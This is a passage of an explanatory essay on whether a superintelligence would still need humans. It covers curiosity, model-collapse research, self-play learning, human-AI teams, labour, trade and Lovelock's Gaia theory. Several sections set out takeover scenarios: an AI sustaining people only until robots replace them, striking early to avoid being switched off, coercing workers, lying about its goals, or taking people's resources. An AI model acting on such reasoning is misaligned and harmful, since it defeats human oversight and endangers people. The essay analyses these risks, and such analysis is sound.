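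A curious superintelligence might also treat people well for a while and then stop. Alexander notes that scientists have sometimes built colonies of very happy rats to see what would happen. Once they knew, they went back to experiments such as timing how long a rat struggles before it drowns.

People have been just as ruthless in stories about curiosity. Herodotus tells of an Egyptian king who wanted to know which nation was the oldest. The king gave two newborn babies to a shepherd and forbade anyone to speak in front of them, to find out which language they would speak on their own. After two years they said something like the Phrygian word for bread. The king concluded that the Phrygians were the oldest nation, and his curiosity was satisfied. The story may not be true, but the king had the kind of interest in humans that Musk hopes an AI will have.

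Yudkowsky and Soares expect that an AI that really did need humans would farm them, as people farm chickens. People need hens because they have no better way to make eggs, but that need has been terrible for the hens. Producers who mainly cared about the number of eggs packed them into miserable conditions because that was cheapest. Farmers also replaced the birds of a thousand years ago with more productive ones, including meat chickens with breasts so large that some can't walk. By the same logic, an AI that valued some human trait would replace the people alive today with people bred for that trait, and house them using as few resources as possible.

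The comparison isn't entirely fair to the curiosity argument. An egg is much the same whether or not the hen is happy, but a person in a cage behaves differently from a free one. A scientist who wants to know how people naturally live has a reason to leave them alone. When Jane Goodall studied wild chimpanzees in Tanzania, she gave them bananas to bring them closer, but this changed the behaviour she was trying to observe by making them fight more.

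Curiosity could give an AI a reason to leave some people free, a reason an egg producer doesn't have with hens. But those people would be free only in the way wild animals are. An AI that didn't want to disturb its subjects wouldn't cure their diseases or stop their wars, just as a careful naturalist doesn't feed a starving wolf. Musk hopes for an AI that helps humanity prosper, but that help would interfere with the AI's observations.

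Human scientists do protect the people they study. They ask for consent, and ethics committees forbid some experiments that would be very informative, such as the Egyptian king's. But they do this because they care about people, and sometimes because the law requires it, even though it often slows their research. Yudkowsky and Soares make the same point about chickens, which they say get better treatment only when someone with some power cares about them directly. A superintelligence could have values like these as well as curiosity, but Musk had hoped that curiosity would make them unnecessary.

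In the remarks that Alexander quotes, Musk based this hope on two concerns about programming morality into an AI. Someone has to decide whose morality to use, and he worried that the AI could then flip to the opposite morality. Alexander sympathised with the first concern but saw little evidence for the second. He added that if goals did flip like that, a maximally curious AI could become a maximally incurious one that preferred moon rocks to people.

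Alexander liked curiosity as one goal among several, but he didn't think it could keep people safe by itself. He suggested building an AI that follows orders and then ordering it to be curious, so that Musk could tell it to stop if it started cutting people open to see how they worked.

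## Would it need what humans know?

A superintelligence that had lost interest in studying humans might still want their knowledge. Today's AI systems learned mostly from text that people wrote, and some writers conclude that AI will keep depending on people for knowledge.

But learning from someone is different from continuing to need them. A woman who learned French from her grandmother can still speak it after her grandmother dies, though she may get rusty with nobody to talk to, and she won't know the latest slang. An AI that learned from humans might similarly keep what it learned, but get worse without a steady supply of human writing, or find it hard to learn anything new without people to tell it or correct it.

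### AI as a product of human culture

*Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues, 2025) compares language models with libraries and markets rather than with minds. A library lets people use what others have written. A market price summarizes what thousands of buyers and sellers know in one number, and people can use it without understanding the details. Farrell and colleagues think a large model does something similar with text. Someone who asks a chatbot for help with a cover letter is drawing on the writing of thousands of earlier job applicants and on the ratings workers gave the model's answers during training.

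On this view, new knowledge has to come from people, because they can look at the world, notice they were wrong and think of new goals. A model can rearrange what people have found and reveal patterns no single person would have seen, but it works best on situations common in its training data and worst on rare or new ones. Farrell and the statistician Cosma Shalizi repeated the main claim in a later essay, *AI as Social Technology*, which calls it a category error to see large models as future agents with motives of their own.

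If Farrell and colleagues are right, a world in which only language models wrote anything would be like a library whose authors had all died. But they see no reason in principle why an artificial system couldn't one day find things out for itself, since human brains do. A superintelligence would have to be able to do this, because it would be better than people at science. So their argument gives us a reason to doubt that today's models will grow into a superintelligence, but it doesn't support the claim that a superintelligence would need us.

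### How a model collapses

The best-known evidence that AI needs a continuing supply of human writing is an effect called model collapse. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) asked what would happen if each generation of models learned from text the previous one had written.

Suppose a model learns about a county's birds from 1,000 sightings that people recorded, one of which is of a hoopoe. It learns that one sighting in a thousand is of a hoopoe, then generates 1,000 new sightings in the proportions it has learned, and the next model learns from those. There is about a 37% chance that none of the new sightings is of a hoopoe. If so, neither the next model nor any model after it will learn that hoopoes exist there, because their data won't include any.

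The common birds also become more or less frequent by chance. If the chain goes on long enough, one species after another will disappear until every sighting is of the same species. If 40% of the original sightings were of sparrows, there is a 40% chance that the last species left is the sparrow. Biologists call this process genetic drift, and it is how small island populations lose rare genes.

Shumailov and colleagues call the loss of rare cases early model collapse. In late collapse, the models' output bears little resemblance to the original data and usually has much less variety. Chance is the main cause, but two other kinds of error can contribute. A model may be too simple for its data. For example, a model that can only represent one peak in the data would describe a room of toddlers and basketball players as mostly people of medium height. Training may also fail to find the best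 version of the model.

The researchers tested the idea on OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta, using text from Wikipedia. They measured perplexity, which is roughly how poorly a model predicts real text, so lower is better. Training on the real text reduced the model's perplexity from 115 to 34. Later generations trained only on generated text had perplexities 20 to 28 points higher. In one example, the ninth generation was given a passage about medieval church towers and continued it with a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours.

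In a second version of the experiment, each generation was also trained on a random 10% of the original text, and the models got only slightly worse.

### What happens if the real data stay

That second result suggests the main reply, which is that the worst forms of collapse happen only if everyone throws away the old data, and people can keep it instead.

Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, compared replacing the data in each generation with adding the new data to the old. They proved the difference for a simple kind of model that fits a straight-line relationship to noisy data. If E is the first model's average squared error, then after n generations:

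replacing the data: error = n × E

adding to the data: error ≤ (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²) × E < 1.65 × E

When each generation's data are added to the old data, the tenth batch is only a tenth of the total, so its random mistakes shift the next model only a tenth as far and add only 1/100 as much to the squared error. The sum over all batches, 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 and so on, never passes a fixed limit. Having more data isn't enough by itself. If each generation discards the old data but produces a larger set of new data to compensate, the sum becomes 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 and so on, which grows slowly but without limit.

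The experiments mostly agreed. Gerstgrasser and colleagues trained a series of small language models on stories for young children. When generated stories replaced the earlier ones, the writing deteriorated, and one model in the tenth generation wrote that "sharing is always easy to share her meal with her mom". When generated stories were added to the earlier ones, the models did as well as before or better. Pictures of faces were a partial exception, because even with accumulated data the error rose slowly and the faces lost minor details such as glasses.

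GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the "real" stories in this experiment. The models stayed stable because they kept learning from this fixed set of stories, even though no human had written them.

Some of the disagreement is about what "model collapse" means. For *Position*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) read 28 papers and found eight definitions. In one case, two teams looked at the same graph of an image generator's error, which doubled by the fifth generation and then levelled off. One team counted any increase as collapse, while the other counted only an increase that never stops. Schaeffer and colleagues think developers can easily avoid the most dramatic forms of collapse, but they take the loss of rare cases seriously.

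Developers who collect text from the web also can't reliably tell which of it people wrote. Turgeman and Tirer (2026), in *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes*, studied this situation in a simple mathematical model. A learner estimates the average and spread of a bell curve from a growing pile of data. Each new batch mixes real samples with samples from the learner's own latest estimate, and the learner can't tell them apart. They proved that the estimate converges on the truth exactly when this sum is infinite:

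Σ (real share of each batch) × (that batch's share of the whole pile)

If the batches are all the same size, the hundredth batch makes up about a hundredth of the pile when it is added. With a constant real share r, the sum is roughly r × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …), which is infinite even if only one sample in a thousand is real. The sum is still infinite if the real share shrinks towards zero slowly enough.

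However, the learner may need a very long time. It learns about as quickly as it would from real data alone when less than half of each batch is generated, but slows down above that. If 90% of each batch is generated, halving the squared error in the average takes roughly 32 times as many rounds, instead of the usual twice as many. A large amount of generated text could therefore do a lot of damage without causing collapse.

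Xie and Hu (2026) are less optimistic. Their survey of the research, *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures*, describes collapse as inevitable for models that train only on generated data, and nearly impossible to reverse. They also warn that even a small proportion of generated data can cause it. Their claim about training only on generated data is compatible with Turgeman and Tirer's theorem, which requires some real data to keep arriving. Whether a small proportion is enough to cause collapse depends on which of the eight definitions one uses.

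### Generated text in practice

Developers already deliberately train models on a lot of generated text. For *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025) trained more than 1,000 language models to find out when it helps. With large amounts of data, models trained on a mixture of one third rephrased web pages and two thirds ordinary ones reached the same accuracy 5 to 10 times faster than models trained on ordinary pages alone. Rephrased pages alone were no better than ordinary ones. Textbooks that a model had written from a few keywords were notably worse on their own, and mixtures containing them showed some of the patterns that theories of model collapse predict.

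Kang and colleagues studied only one round of training on generated text, so they couldn't tell whether damage would build up over many rounds. The generated text that helped most was also a rewording of text already on the web.

The French company Pleias went further in *It's All Training* (2026). Its researchers started with 58,698 Wikipedia articles and had language models turn them into about a thousand times as much text, written as questions, answers and reasoning. They then trained new models only on that text. One with about 600 million parameters came within 5 percentage points of a similar-sized model, Qwen3-0.6B, on multiple-choice tests and within 1 point on open-ended ones, despite training on far less data. It did much worse on tests that depend on broad knowledge of the web.

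This is the company's own evaluation, but it suggests that a model can learn a lot from a small, well-chosen library. It isn't evidence that a model can do without people's writing altogether, because people wrote the articles and the models that expanded them had already learned from much larger collections.

Generated text is also more useful for training if something checks it first. *Statistical Analysis of Synthetic Data with Verification* (2026) cites experiments in which checked text was much better for training than unchecked text, and sometimes better than the full set of human-written examples. But *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* (2026) finds that a checker with narrow experience can make matters worse by throwing out the variety that later generations of models need.

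As of late 2026, the dispute is mainly about how much damage generated text does in realistic conditions. Models trained in a closed loop collapse if their original data is discarded. Developers can avoid this by keeping that data, adding to it and checking what the models generate, though the models may still lose rare details. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) finds that, in networks of models that learn from one another, a model can train entirely on generated data without collapsing if its sources are stable.

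A superintelligence could therefore avoid collapse without keeping any people. It could permanently keep a copy of everything humans had written, which would fit in a small building, and collect fresh data by observing the world. In Turgeman and Tirer's theorem, a sample is "real" if it comes from the thing the learner is trying to describe, whether or not a human supplied it. A camera in a hedge could provide the bird model with data on hoopoes as well as a birdwatcher could. The AI would need people as a source of fresh data only if it wanted data about people.

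### Learning from results

Preventing decay is easier than discovering something new. An AI that only imitated people might never know much more than they do. The strongest evidence that an AI doesn't have to imitate people comes from systems that practise on their own.

DeepMind's program AlphaGo learned partly from records of human games before it beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, in 2016. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero (2017), began with only the rules and learned by playing against itself. After three days and nearly five million games, it won 100 games to 0 against the version that had defeated Lee. During training, it rediscovered some standard sequences of moves that people had worked out over centuries, then came to prefer others.

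AlphaGo Zero learned only from games it had generated itself, yet it improved instead of collapsing, because the rules of Go determined who won each game. A version that had learned something false about Go would tend to lose to one that hadn't. Each result therefore gave the program new information, which the bird models never got from their made-up sightings.

Go is unusually convenient because its rules are simple and a computer can play millions of games. *Absolute Zero* (2025), by Andrew Zhao and colleagues, applied a similar method to a language model that invents its own programming exercises. The model might predict a program's output from its input, find an input that would produce a given output, or write a program that fits several examples. A computer runs the code to check the answer. The model gets a reward for solving exercises and for setting ones that are neither too easy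 nor impossible. It did better overall on tests of programming and mathematics than comparable models that had practised on tens of thousands of examples chosen by people.

The model had already been trained on a great deal of human text, so it was less independent of people than AlphaGo Zero. But after that, it no longer needed anyone to write or mark its exercises. This weakens the comparison with libraries, since a library doesn't improve by testing ideas.

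David Silver, who led the AlphaGo project, and Richard Sutton, a pioneer of learning by trial and error, expect this approach to spread. In their 2025 essay *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, they argue that AI will soon learn mainly from the results of its own actions, because human data is running out and can't take AI beyond what people know. An AI trained to reason like people 5,000 years ago, they write, might have explained physical events by spirits, and one trained to reason like people 300 years ago, by Newton's mechanics. To do better than its teachers, an AI would have to make predictions and check whether they came true.

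The method works best in subjects such as programming and mathematics, where, as Zitnik noted, a computer can often check an answer using almost no resources. An AI can then make millions of mistakes and learn from all of them.

Where tests are slow or impossible, as in much of medicine and history, an AI would need another way to check its answers. If it used another AI's opinion, the two might agree on the same mistake, and more practice would make them more confident in it.

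People now provide this check in some cases, by judging whether an essay is clear or a theory is plausible. For some questions, such as whether humans find a joke funny, asking them is also the most direct test. But for most questions about the universe, a human opinion is only a substitute for evidence that is slow or expensive to get. A superintelligence would value these opinions less as its own judgement improved, and it could replace many of them with experiments. Whether people could help it decide which questions are worth asking is a separate issue.

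### Would it do better with a human partner?

A person might know less than an AI and still improve its decisions. Chess once seemed a good example. Garry Kasparov lost a match to IBM's Deep Blue in 1997, and the next year he promoted a form of chess in which each player could consult a computer. In 2005, two American amateurs with three ordinary computers won an online tournament that also included grandmasters with computers. The amateurs were good at deciding which program to trust in which position, and people cited their win for years as proof that a human and a machine together beat either alone.

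Chess programs then became much stronger. Yudkowsky and Soares say on the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that a human and an AI together now play better than a human alone but worse than an AI alone. Correspondence chess, in which players can take days over a move and may use computers, gives some support to the idea that people no longer add much, because the best players draw nearly all their games. But they could also be drawing because perfect play leads to a draw, in which case neither a human nor a stronger program could improve the result.

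*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured how well people did alone, how well the AI did alone, and how well they did together. The paper expressed the 370 resulting comparisons as Hedges' g, the difference between two averages divided by how widely individual results typically vary.

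The teams did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (g = −0.23). The average hides a large split:

| Comparison with the better of the two alone | Hedges' g |
|---|---|
| All experiments | −0.23 |
| Choosing between fixed options | −0.27 |
| Creating something, such as a text or image | +0.19 |
| People were better than the AI | +0.46 |
| The AI was better than people | −0.54 |

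The result for creative tasks is based on only 34 comparisons and could be due to chance, although the difference between creative tasks and choices probably isn't. In the last two rows, which matter most here, people improved the results when they were the stronger partner and made them worse when they were the weaker one.

Two tasks from a single study show how this can happen. The AI was right 73% of the time in both. At recognising birds, people alone were right 81% of the time and teams of people and AI 90%. At spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time and the teams 69%, which was worse than the AI alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to overrule the AI. Telling people how confident the AI was, or why it had given its answer, made no significant difference on average.

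Doctors have had similar trouble. In a trial by Ethan Goh and colleagues (2024), 50 doctors worked through written cases. Those who could use GPT-4 had a median score of 76%, compared with 74% for those who had only their usual resources. GPT-4 alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it.

If this pattern lasts, human involvement will worsen the results of more and more tasks as AI improves. But the experiments are a poor model of how a superintelligence would use human advice. In more than 95% of the systems that Vaccaro and colleagues studied, a person made the final decision. A superintelligence would make its own decisions, and could ignore any human opinion it asked for. The analysis also left out tasks that people and AI can do only together, and nearly all its experiments had the person and the AI each do the whole task instead of dividing it between them.

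The value of information, which gave the farmer a reason to test her soil, is a better guide. Suppose a superintelligence is 99% sure that the answer to a yes-or-no question is yes. It asks a human expert who is right 80% of the time and whose mistakes have nothing to do with its own, and she says no. The odds in favour of yes fall from 99 to 1 to:

99 × (0.2 ÷ 0.8) ≈ 25 to 1

The AI is still about 96% sure and does what it would have done anyway, so her opinion didn't help it. If it had been only 70% sure, the same answer would have reduced its confidence to 37% and changed its mind. A much weaker partner can therefore help, but only with questions on which the stronger one is unsure. A superintelligence would have reason to ask the expert if she had seen something it hadn't, but not if she only had the same facts and thought about them less well.

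### What people could still tell it

How much AI still needs human knowledge depends on the task. In Go and chess, the best programs no longer need to learn from human games. In programming and formal mathematics, a model can set its own exercises and check its answers, although it has usually been trained on human text first. In history, politics and much of medicine, human records still provide most of the material to learn from, and a human is often the only available judge of an answer.

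A superintelligence wouldn't necessarily depend on us in the same ways. Today's models need so much human writing partly because they learn inefficiently. A child hears perhaps 100 million words before her teens and learns to speak well. Meta trained Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words, more than 100,000 times as much. A mind that learned as efficiently as a child might need very little of our writing, and could get much of its knowledge by observing the world.

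AlphaGo Zero learned Go without studying human games, but it is only weak evidence that a superintelligence wouldn't need human knowledge. The rules of Go fully describe the game, so AlphaGo Zero could practise on a perfect copy of it. A superintelligence would have no such copy of the universe and might find human records a very useful shortcut. It could presumably rediscover chemistry without them, but it would waste a lot of time. It would therefore have a reason to keep chemistry books, and possibly to ask chemists about what the books leave out.

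Some knowledge never gets into books. A canal lock-keeper knows which gate sticks after a frost, and an old woman remembers what her village was like before a dam flooded it. An AI could learn about the gate by installing a sensor, but it might have no way to learn about the village except by asking her. If it wanted a complete account of human life, it would need people as informants, and no amount of intelligence would make up for a lost memory.

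But an AI that aimed to understand the universe might not care what was in the village. Even if it did, it would eventually finish asking. It could run a copy of itself for every person alive and talk to each of them for two hours a day. After three years, it would have spent more than 2,000 hours with each person, and most people would have little left to tell it except what had happened that week.

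## Would it need human labour, trade or a living planet?

Even after learning everything people could tell it, a superintelligence would still run on machines that, for now, only people can build and maintain.

An AI that killed everyone today would also doom itself, according to a post by the research group AI Impacts. Its electricity would probably fail long before its specialised chips wore out. The chips themselves last only five to seven years, and making new ones takes one of the most complicated supply chains ever created, in which a few companies control each step and engineers carry much of the knowledge in their heads.

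So an AI with long-term goals has a reason to keep people alive until it can do their work. It might be confident that it could run a chip factory after reading the manuals, but its whole future would then depend on skills it had never tried. It could practise first, but AI Impacts points out that people could much more easily notice an AI making its own chips than tell whether it was lying about its goals.

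One commenter complained that the post never tries to solve these problems from the AI's point of view, and so overlooks partial solutions such as stockpiling chips or sparing only the people whose work the AI needs.

### When machines could maintain themselves

In her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, Ajeya Cotra of METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, describes what it would take for AI to stop needing humans. A self-sufficient AI population would include the chips, power stations, factories and robots that support it, and could go on copying itself indefinitely even if every human died. It could make room for the first extra copies by improving its software. After that, it would have to dig mines, build factories and protect itself against rare dangers such as geomagnetic storms.

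In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Cotra and Timothy B. Lee disagree by decades about when AI will no longer need humans. Cotra thinks this is more likely than not within ten years. Lee, a journalist who has written about robots and self-driving cars, puts the chance at less than 10% within twenty years. His median guess is fifty years, and he thinks there is a 10% to 20% chance that it never happens.

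Lee doubts that robots will soon match the human hand, which can pick up a fragile object without crushing it, or the human body, which can work for decades and heal its own cuts. He has also seen promising robots spread slowly, such as a sidewalk robot he wrote about six years ago that delivered lunches perfectly well but still isn't common. Cotra thinks the main problem is robots' brains, not their bodies. If she is right, better AI would make today's robot bodies much more useful. She also thinks a superintelligence might skip humanoid robots and invent tiny machines that copy themselves as bacteria do.

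Lee and Cotra also disagree about whether AIs could replace workers' practical knowledge. Lee imagines that everyone in the semiconductor industry disappears, leaving the machines and textbooks behind. He thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories, because thousands of people in Taiwan know things like which settings keep a particular machine from going wrong. Cotra replies that companies stand to make a lot of money by training AIs to do these jobs, and that more capable AIs could learn the rest by trial and error.

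If machines learned to do everything, they could multiply quickly. In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, Binder (2026) used US government tables of what 402 industries buy from one another to calculate that a fully automated economy using 2017 production methods could double its physical output about once a year. A $30,000 robot working around the clock in place of someone paid $30 an hour would pay for itself in 1,000 hours, or about six weeks. Growth would be slower at first, because the first doubling of electricity generation would take about four years. But Binder assumes that AI can already do human cognitive work and control robots, and Cotra and Lee disagree mostly about when that will be true.

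Binder also considers what would happen if people still had to do one task in twenty. The workers freed from the other nineteen could do that one, so production could grow twentyfold before it ran short of people. This is a good reply to the claim that a few hard-to-automate tasks would prevent rapid growth, but an economy that needs people for even 5% of its work would still stop without them. Lee expects tasks that need people to remain for a long time across the world, in places like Chilean mines and the crawl spaces where technicians connect fibre-optic cables.

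A later post on Planned Obsolescence defines three milestones that show how the need for human labour could fade. Machines reach *adequacy* in an industry when they can barely produce something without people. Farming hasn't reached it, because even the best combine harvester would stand idle if nobody could work on farms. Machines reach *parity* when losing the AIs would do more damage than losing the humans, and *supremacy* when removing the humans would increase output. Yudkowsky and Soares describe supremacy on the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, where they say that humans would only slow down a superintelligence that was building a power plant.

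An AI that has reached adequacy could survive without humans, but it would still lose something if we disappeared. This remains true until it reaches supremacy, when humans are no longer useful to it.

### Cooperation for a time

As long as an AI needs human workers, it has a reason to keep them fed and the electricity running. An AI that plans for millions of years would lose very little by waiting, so it could easily take another decade to make sure its robots worked. But people might use that decade to switch it off or build a rival. If the AI thought this likely enough, it might act before it was ready.

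An AI that needed human workers also wouldn't have to let them make decisions. Cotra thinks AIs could take over the world while still depending on people for physical work. Lee agrees that an AI could in theory run a society in which people wore cameras and earpieces and did exactly as they were told, perhaps a decade or more before robots could replace them. He doesn't think people would put up with it.

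People might have less choice about sustaining an AI as the number of workers it needed fell. Cotra guesses that sustaining today's AIs takes tens of millions of people. An AI would find it very hard to coerce or persuade that many people on several continents without anyone stopping it. If it needed only a few hundred, it could look for volunteers.

Emerson's account of dependence suggests that the AI would also try to end its need for us by finding another source of labour. This may not be hard, since companies already want to automate these jobs and are helping to build the replacement. The AI would cooperate with us while it needed our labour, but we shouldn't expect that cooperation to last once it had an alternative.

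### Humans as a backup

An AI might keep people in case its machines failed. Vernor Vinge, the novelist and mathematician who popularised the idea of a technological singularity, suggested this in a talk. According to the Long Now Foundation (2007), he thought AIs would be wise enough to keep humans as a backup because our minds can work without massive connectivity. He answered "about four hours" when someone asked how long AIs would be smart enough to exterminate us but not yet wise enough to keep us.

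A severe solar storm could knock out power grids and satellites, and a hidden software fault could disable every copy of an AI at once. People could still walk, talk, grow food and improvise repairs, and they can reproduce without factories.

But the AI could have other backups. Suppose a disaster disables its main computers, and there is a 1% chance that a sealed copy underground fails too. If people could then restart the AI half the time, keeping humanity would reduce the risk of permanent loss from 1% to 0.5%. A second sealed copy, as reliable as the first, would reduce it to 0.01% if the two failed independently.

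The case for humans depends on that proviso. Two machines might share an unnoticed fault, whereas human brains are so different from computers that they probably wouldn't have it. This is a real advantage, but an AI could get much of it by building its backups from different materials, running different software on them and putting one on the Moon.

People might also be bad at the job. If Lee is right that humanity could need decades to restart the chip industry today, with the factories intact and plenty of engineers in other fields, people would do much worse after a century in which robots had done all the work. The AI would have to train generation after generation in skills they never used. It would also need people with enough initiative to cope with a disaster it hadn't foreseen, and such people might decide to leave it switched off.

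Yudkowsky and Soares suspect that people often start with an outcome they like and then look for reasons an AI might want it. That seems true of this argument, since an engineer who had to protect a computer from solar storms probably wouldn't start by setting up a community of people.

### Comparative advantage

An AI that was better than people at everything could still gain by trading with them. The economist David Ricardo explained why in 1817, using England and Portugal, and his argument works for any two parties that differ in what they are *relatively* good at. Suppose an AI and a human can each make theorems or tools:

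| | Theorems in an hour | Or tools in an hour | What one tool costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 100 | 50 | 2 theorems |
| Human | 1 | 2 | half a theorem |

The AI is a hundred times better than the human at proving theorems but only twenty-five times better at making tools. It gives up two theorems for each tool it makes, while the human gives up only half a theorem. So both can gain if the human trades tools for the AI's theorems, one for one.

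The human spends an hour making 2 tools and trades them for 2 theorems, when she could have proved only 1 in that time. The AI could prove 4 theorems in the time it would need to make the tools itself. It gives the human 2 theorems for them, so it gains 2. People could therefore be useful to a superintelligence even if they had no talent that it lacked, as long as they could make something it wanted.

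But the human also uses food, land and energy. Suppose the resources that sustain her for an hour could run the AI for a tenth of an hour, long enough to prove 10 theorems. Her 2 tools save the AI only enough time to prove 4, even if it gives her nothing in return, so it would do better to take her resources and make its own tools. If it trades one theorem for each tool, it gains only 2 theorems, so trading with her beats taking her resources only if they would run the AI for less than a fiftieth of an hour, or 72 seconds.

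Ricardo's theory doesn't rule this out, because it assumes that both parties exist and keep what they own. It shows that both can do better by trading than by leaving each other alone, but one of them might do better still by robbing the other. In his example, Portugal makes both wine and cloth with less labour than England and still gains by buying English cloth, but the example leaves out the option of invading England.

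Humans don't trade with ants, but that may have more to do with communication than with power. If ants could understand an offer, we might give them sugar to stay out of the kitchen, which would be less trouble than poisoning them. A superintelligence could certainly make us an offer, so it might trade with us even if it were as far above us as we are above ants. But it could trade with us and still steal from us. European colonists in North America bought furs from Native Americans for generations and still took most of their land.

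### Would scarce computing power protect human work?

The economist Noah Smith thinks people might keep well-paid jobs even if AI could do all of them better. In Noahpinion's *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, he imagines an hour's medical appointment that creates $1,000 of value with an AI doctor and $200 with a human one. If the same computing power could create $2,000 by doing electrical engineering, using it for the appointment would waste $1,000. So it makes more sense for the AI to do the engineering and the human to see the patient.

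Many readers told Smith that computing would become too cheap for this to matter. He replied that the supply would still be limited at any moment, and that a richer society would find more valuable uses for it. He is right that some work would always be the best use of a person's time, but that work might not pay enough to live on.

Smith acknowledges this problem and gives the example of horses. Horses had a comparative advantage in pulling things, but when motor vehicles arrived, people found better uses for the city land and human effort that horses required. He worries that AI could compete with us for energy in the same way, making food and fuel too expensive for most people. When he republished the essay in 2026, he said it amounted to a case for limiting how much land and energy data centres can use.

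His main reason for hope is that chips are hard to make. The cost of a chip factory has tended to double every four years, even though energy prices haven't changed much. If something other than energy limits the supply of chips, an AI couldn't get many more by taking the energy that people need.

Binder's calculations make this less reassuring. He finds that the chips and robots needed for automation would take up only a small part of an automated economy's output, and that even a tenfold rise in their cost wouldn't slow its growth much. Limits on computing power might therefore matter less each year. Suppose the resources that sustain our toolmaker for an hour would run the AI for only a four-hundredth of an hour today. The AI would gain much more by trading with her than by taking those resources. But if the time they could run it doubled every year, then after three years it would gain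 as much by taking them as by trading, and after that it would gain more.

Today's wages may be a poor guide to future demand for human labour. Smith describes an economic model by Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh in which human labour stays very valuable as long as there are a few tasks only people can do. When machines take over the last of these tasks, wages suddenly collapse, though not to zero.

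Someone who lives on her wages could starve even if the AI never stole anything. It wouldn't pay her more than 2 theorems for a tool, because it could make its own for that, so she could earn at most 4 theorems an hour. If the AI would pay 10 theorems for the resources that keep her alive, she couldn't afford them. But if she owned ten times the resources she needed, she could rent most of them to the AI and live comfortably without making any tools. Her property would protect her much better than her comparative advantage, as long as the AI respected it.

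Smith assumes that humans own the AIs and receive their profits, and he worries that this could change. Musk doesn't expect people to keep control of a superintelligence, so the worry applies to his plan.

### Lovelock's living planet

The scientist James Lovelock thought intelligent machines would need all of life on Earth. His Gaia theory holds that living things, rocks, oceans and the atmosphere form a system that keeps the planet fit for life. In *Novacene* (2019), he predicted that electronic beings would soon design and build themselves and think roughly 10,000 times faster than we do. He called them cyborgs, although they would contain no flesh.

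In *Gaia Will Soon Belong to the Cyborgs*, an extract from his book, Lovelock (2020) says that cyborgs "will need us and the whole organic world" to keep the Earth cool, and that this would prevent a war between humans and machines. However, he qualifies this by saying they would need us "initially at least".

The Sun has been growing hotter for billions of years, and life has helped keep the Earth from doing the same. Plants and plankton remove carbon dioxide from the air, and much of the carbon ends up in chalk and limestone. Lovelock liked a simpler example, reported by the NZ Herald, in which a conifer stays cooler than a nearby slate roof on a hot day because the tree evaporates water.

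If the oceans became hot enough, the extra water vapour would trap more heat, which would evaporate more water. In *Gaia’s Fever*, Lovelock put the limit for any kind of life on an ocean planet at an average temperature of 47°C, compared with about 15°C on Earth today. Beyond that, he thought, the Earth would become like Venus, uninhabitable even for machines. He considered this very unlikely in the imaginable future, but feared that an asteroid or a huge volcanic eruption could disable the Earth's cooling system.

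Gaia theory is controversial. The Earth scientist Toby Tyrrell examined the evidence in a 2013 book and rejected the theory. Even if Lovelock was right about what keeps the planet cool, forests and plankton would do most of the cooling, and would have done so for hundreds of millions of years before there were any people. An AI that wanted to protect them might see humans, who clear forests and burn coal, as one of the threats to them.

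In a Science Focus interview, James Lovelock said that humans contribute to the system mainly through their intelligence. That would be a good reason to keep us if nothing more intelligent were available, but he was describing a planet full of cyborgs more intelligent than we are.

The AI may not need the forests. If it only wants a lower temperature, it could put mirrors in space to reflect sunlight. Lovelock conceded in the same interview that the cyborgs could easily do this, and that humans might manage it too. He still expected the cyborgs to cooperate with the rest of life, but he gave no reason why they would have to.

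They would also have plenty of time to build the mirrors, since he expected several hundred million years to pass before the Sun became too hot for life. To a mind 10,000 times faster than ours, 300 million years would feel like 3 trillion. He told Discover that the cyborgs might not worry about anything so distant.

Lovelock's argument is weakest for machines that can leave. He thought they might eventually move somewhere more comfortable, but he couldn't think of anywhere in the Solar System better than the Earth. The Earth is certainly the best place for people, but machines don't breathe, and air and water corrode many metals. In orbit around the Sun, machines could have constant sunlight. They would have to radiate their waste heat into space, which is harder than cooling a computer with air or water, but life on Earth couldn't help them do that.

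He also believed that we were the only beings in the universe who understood it, and that through us the cosmos had begun to understand itself. He called us the cyborgs' parents because electronic life couldn't have arisen from rocks and gas without something like us to make it.

If he was right, superintelligence could not come into existence without humans. But he also compared the Earth to a midwife, whose help is needed only around a birth. Once the cyborgs could reproduce and study the universe themselves, they would no longer need us in that role. They might be grateful, or they might, as he suggested, put some of us on display, as Kew Gardens in London does with plants.

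Lovelock didn't find this frightening. He hoped humans would enjoy a peaceful retirement while the machines took over, and he expected the new age to end nearly four billion years of biological life on Earth. He thought we should be proud of that as well as sad.

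## Would it need human values to know what is worth understanding?

A superintelligence that no longer needed people's knowledge or labour might still want them to tell it which truths matter.

New truths are easy to find. A machine could find one every microsecond by adding random numbers. For example, 48,213 + 7,790 = 56,003, and quite possibly nobody has written that down before. Calculating the digits of pi would yield further facts without end. On the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares mention random arithmetic equations as truths that an AI might pursue instead of the kind people tend to express.

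Musk told Patel that understanding the universe means being "curious about all things in the universe". But no mind can study everything, so it has to choose what to study, and the instruction to understand the universe includes no criterion for choosing.

### Which truths matter

The philosopher Philip Kitcher gave an influential account of this choice in *Science, Truth, and Democracy* (2001). He compares scientists with mapmakers, whose maps reflect the interests of their societies. The Carnegie Council's review of the book quotes his view that scientists choose questions according to what matters to people at their "particular stage in the evolution of human culture".

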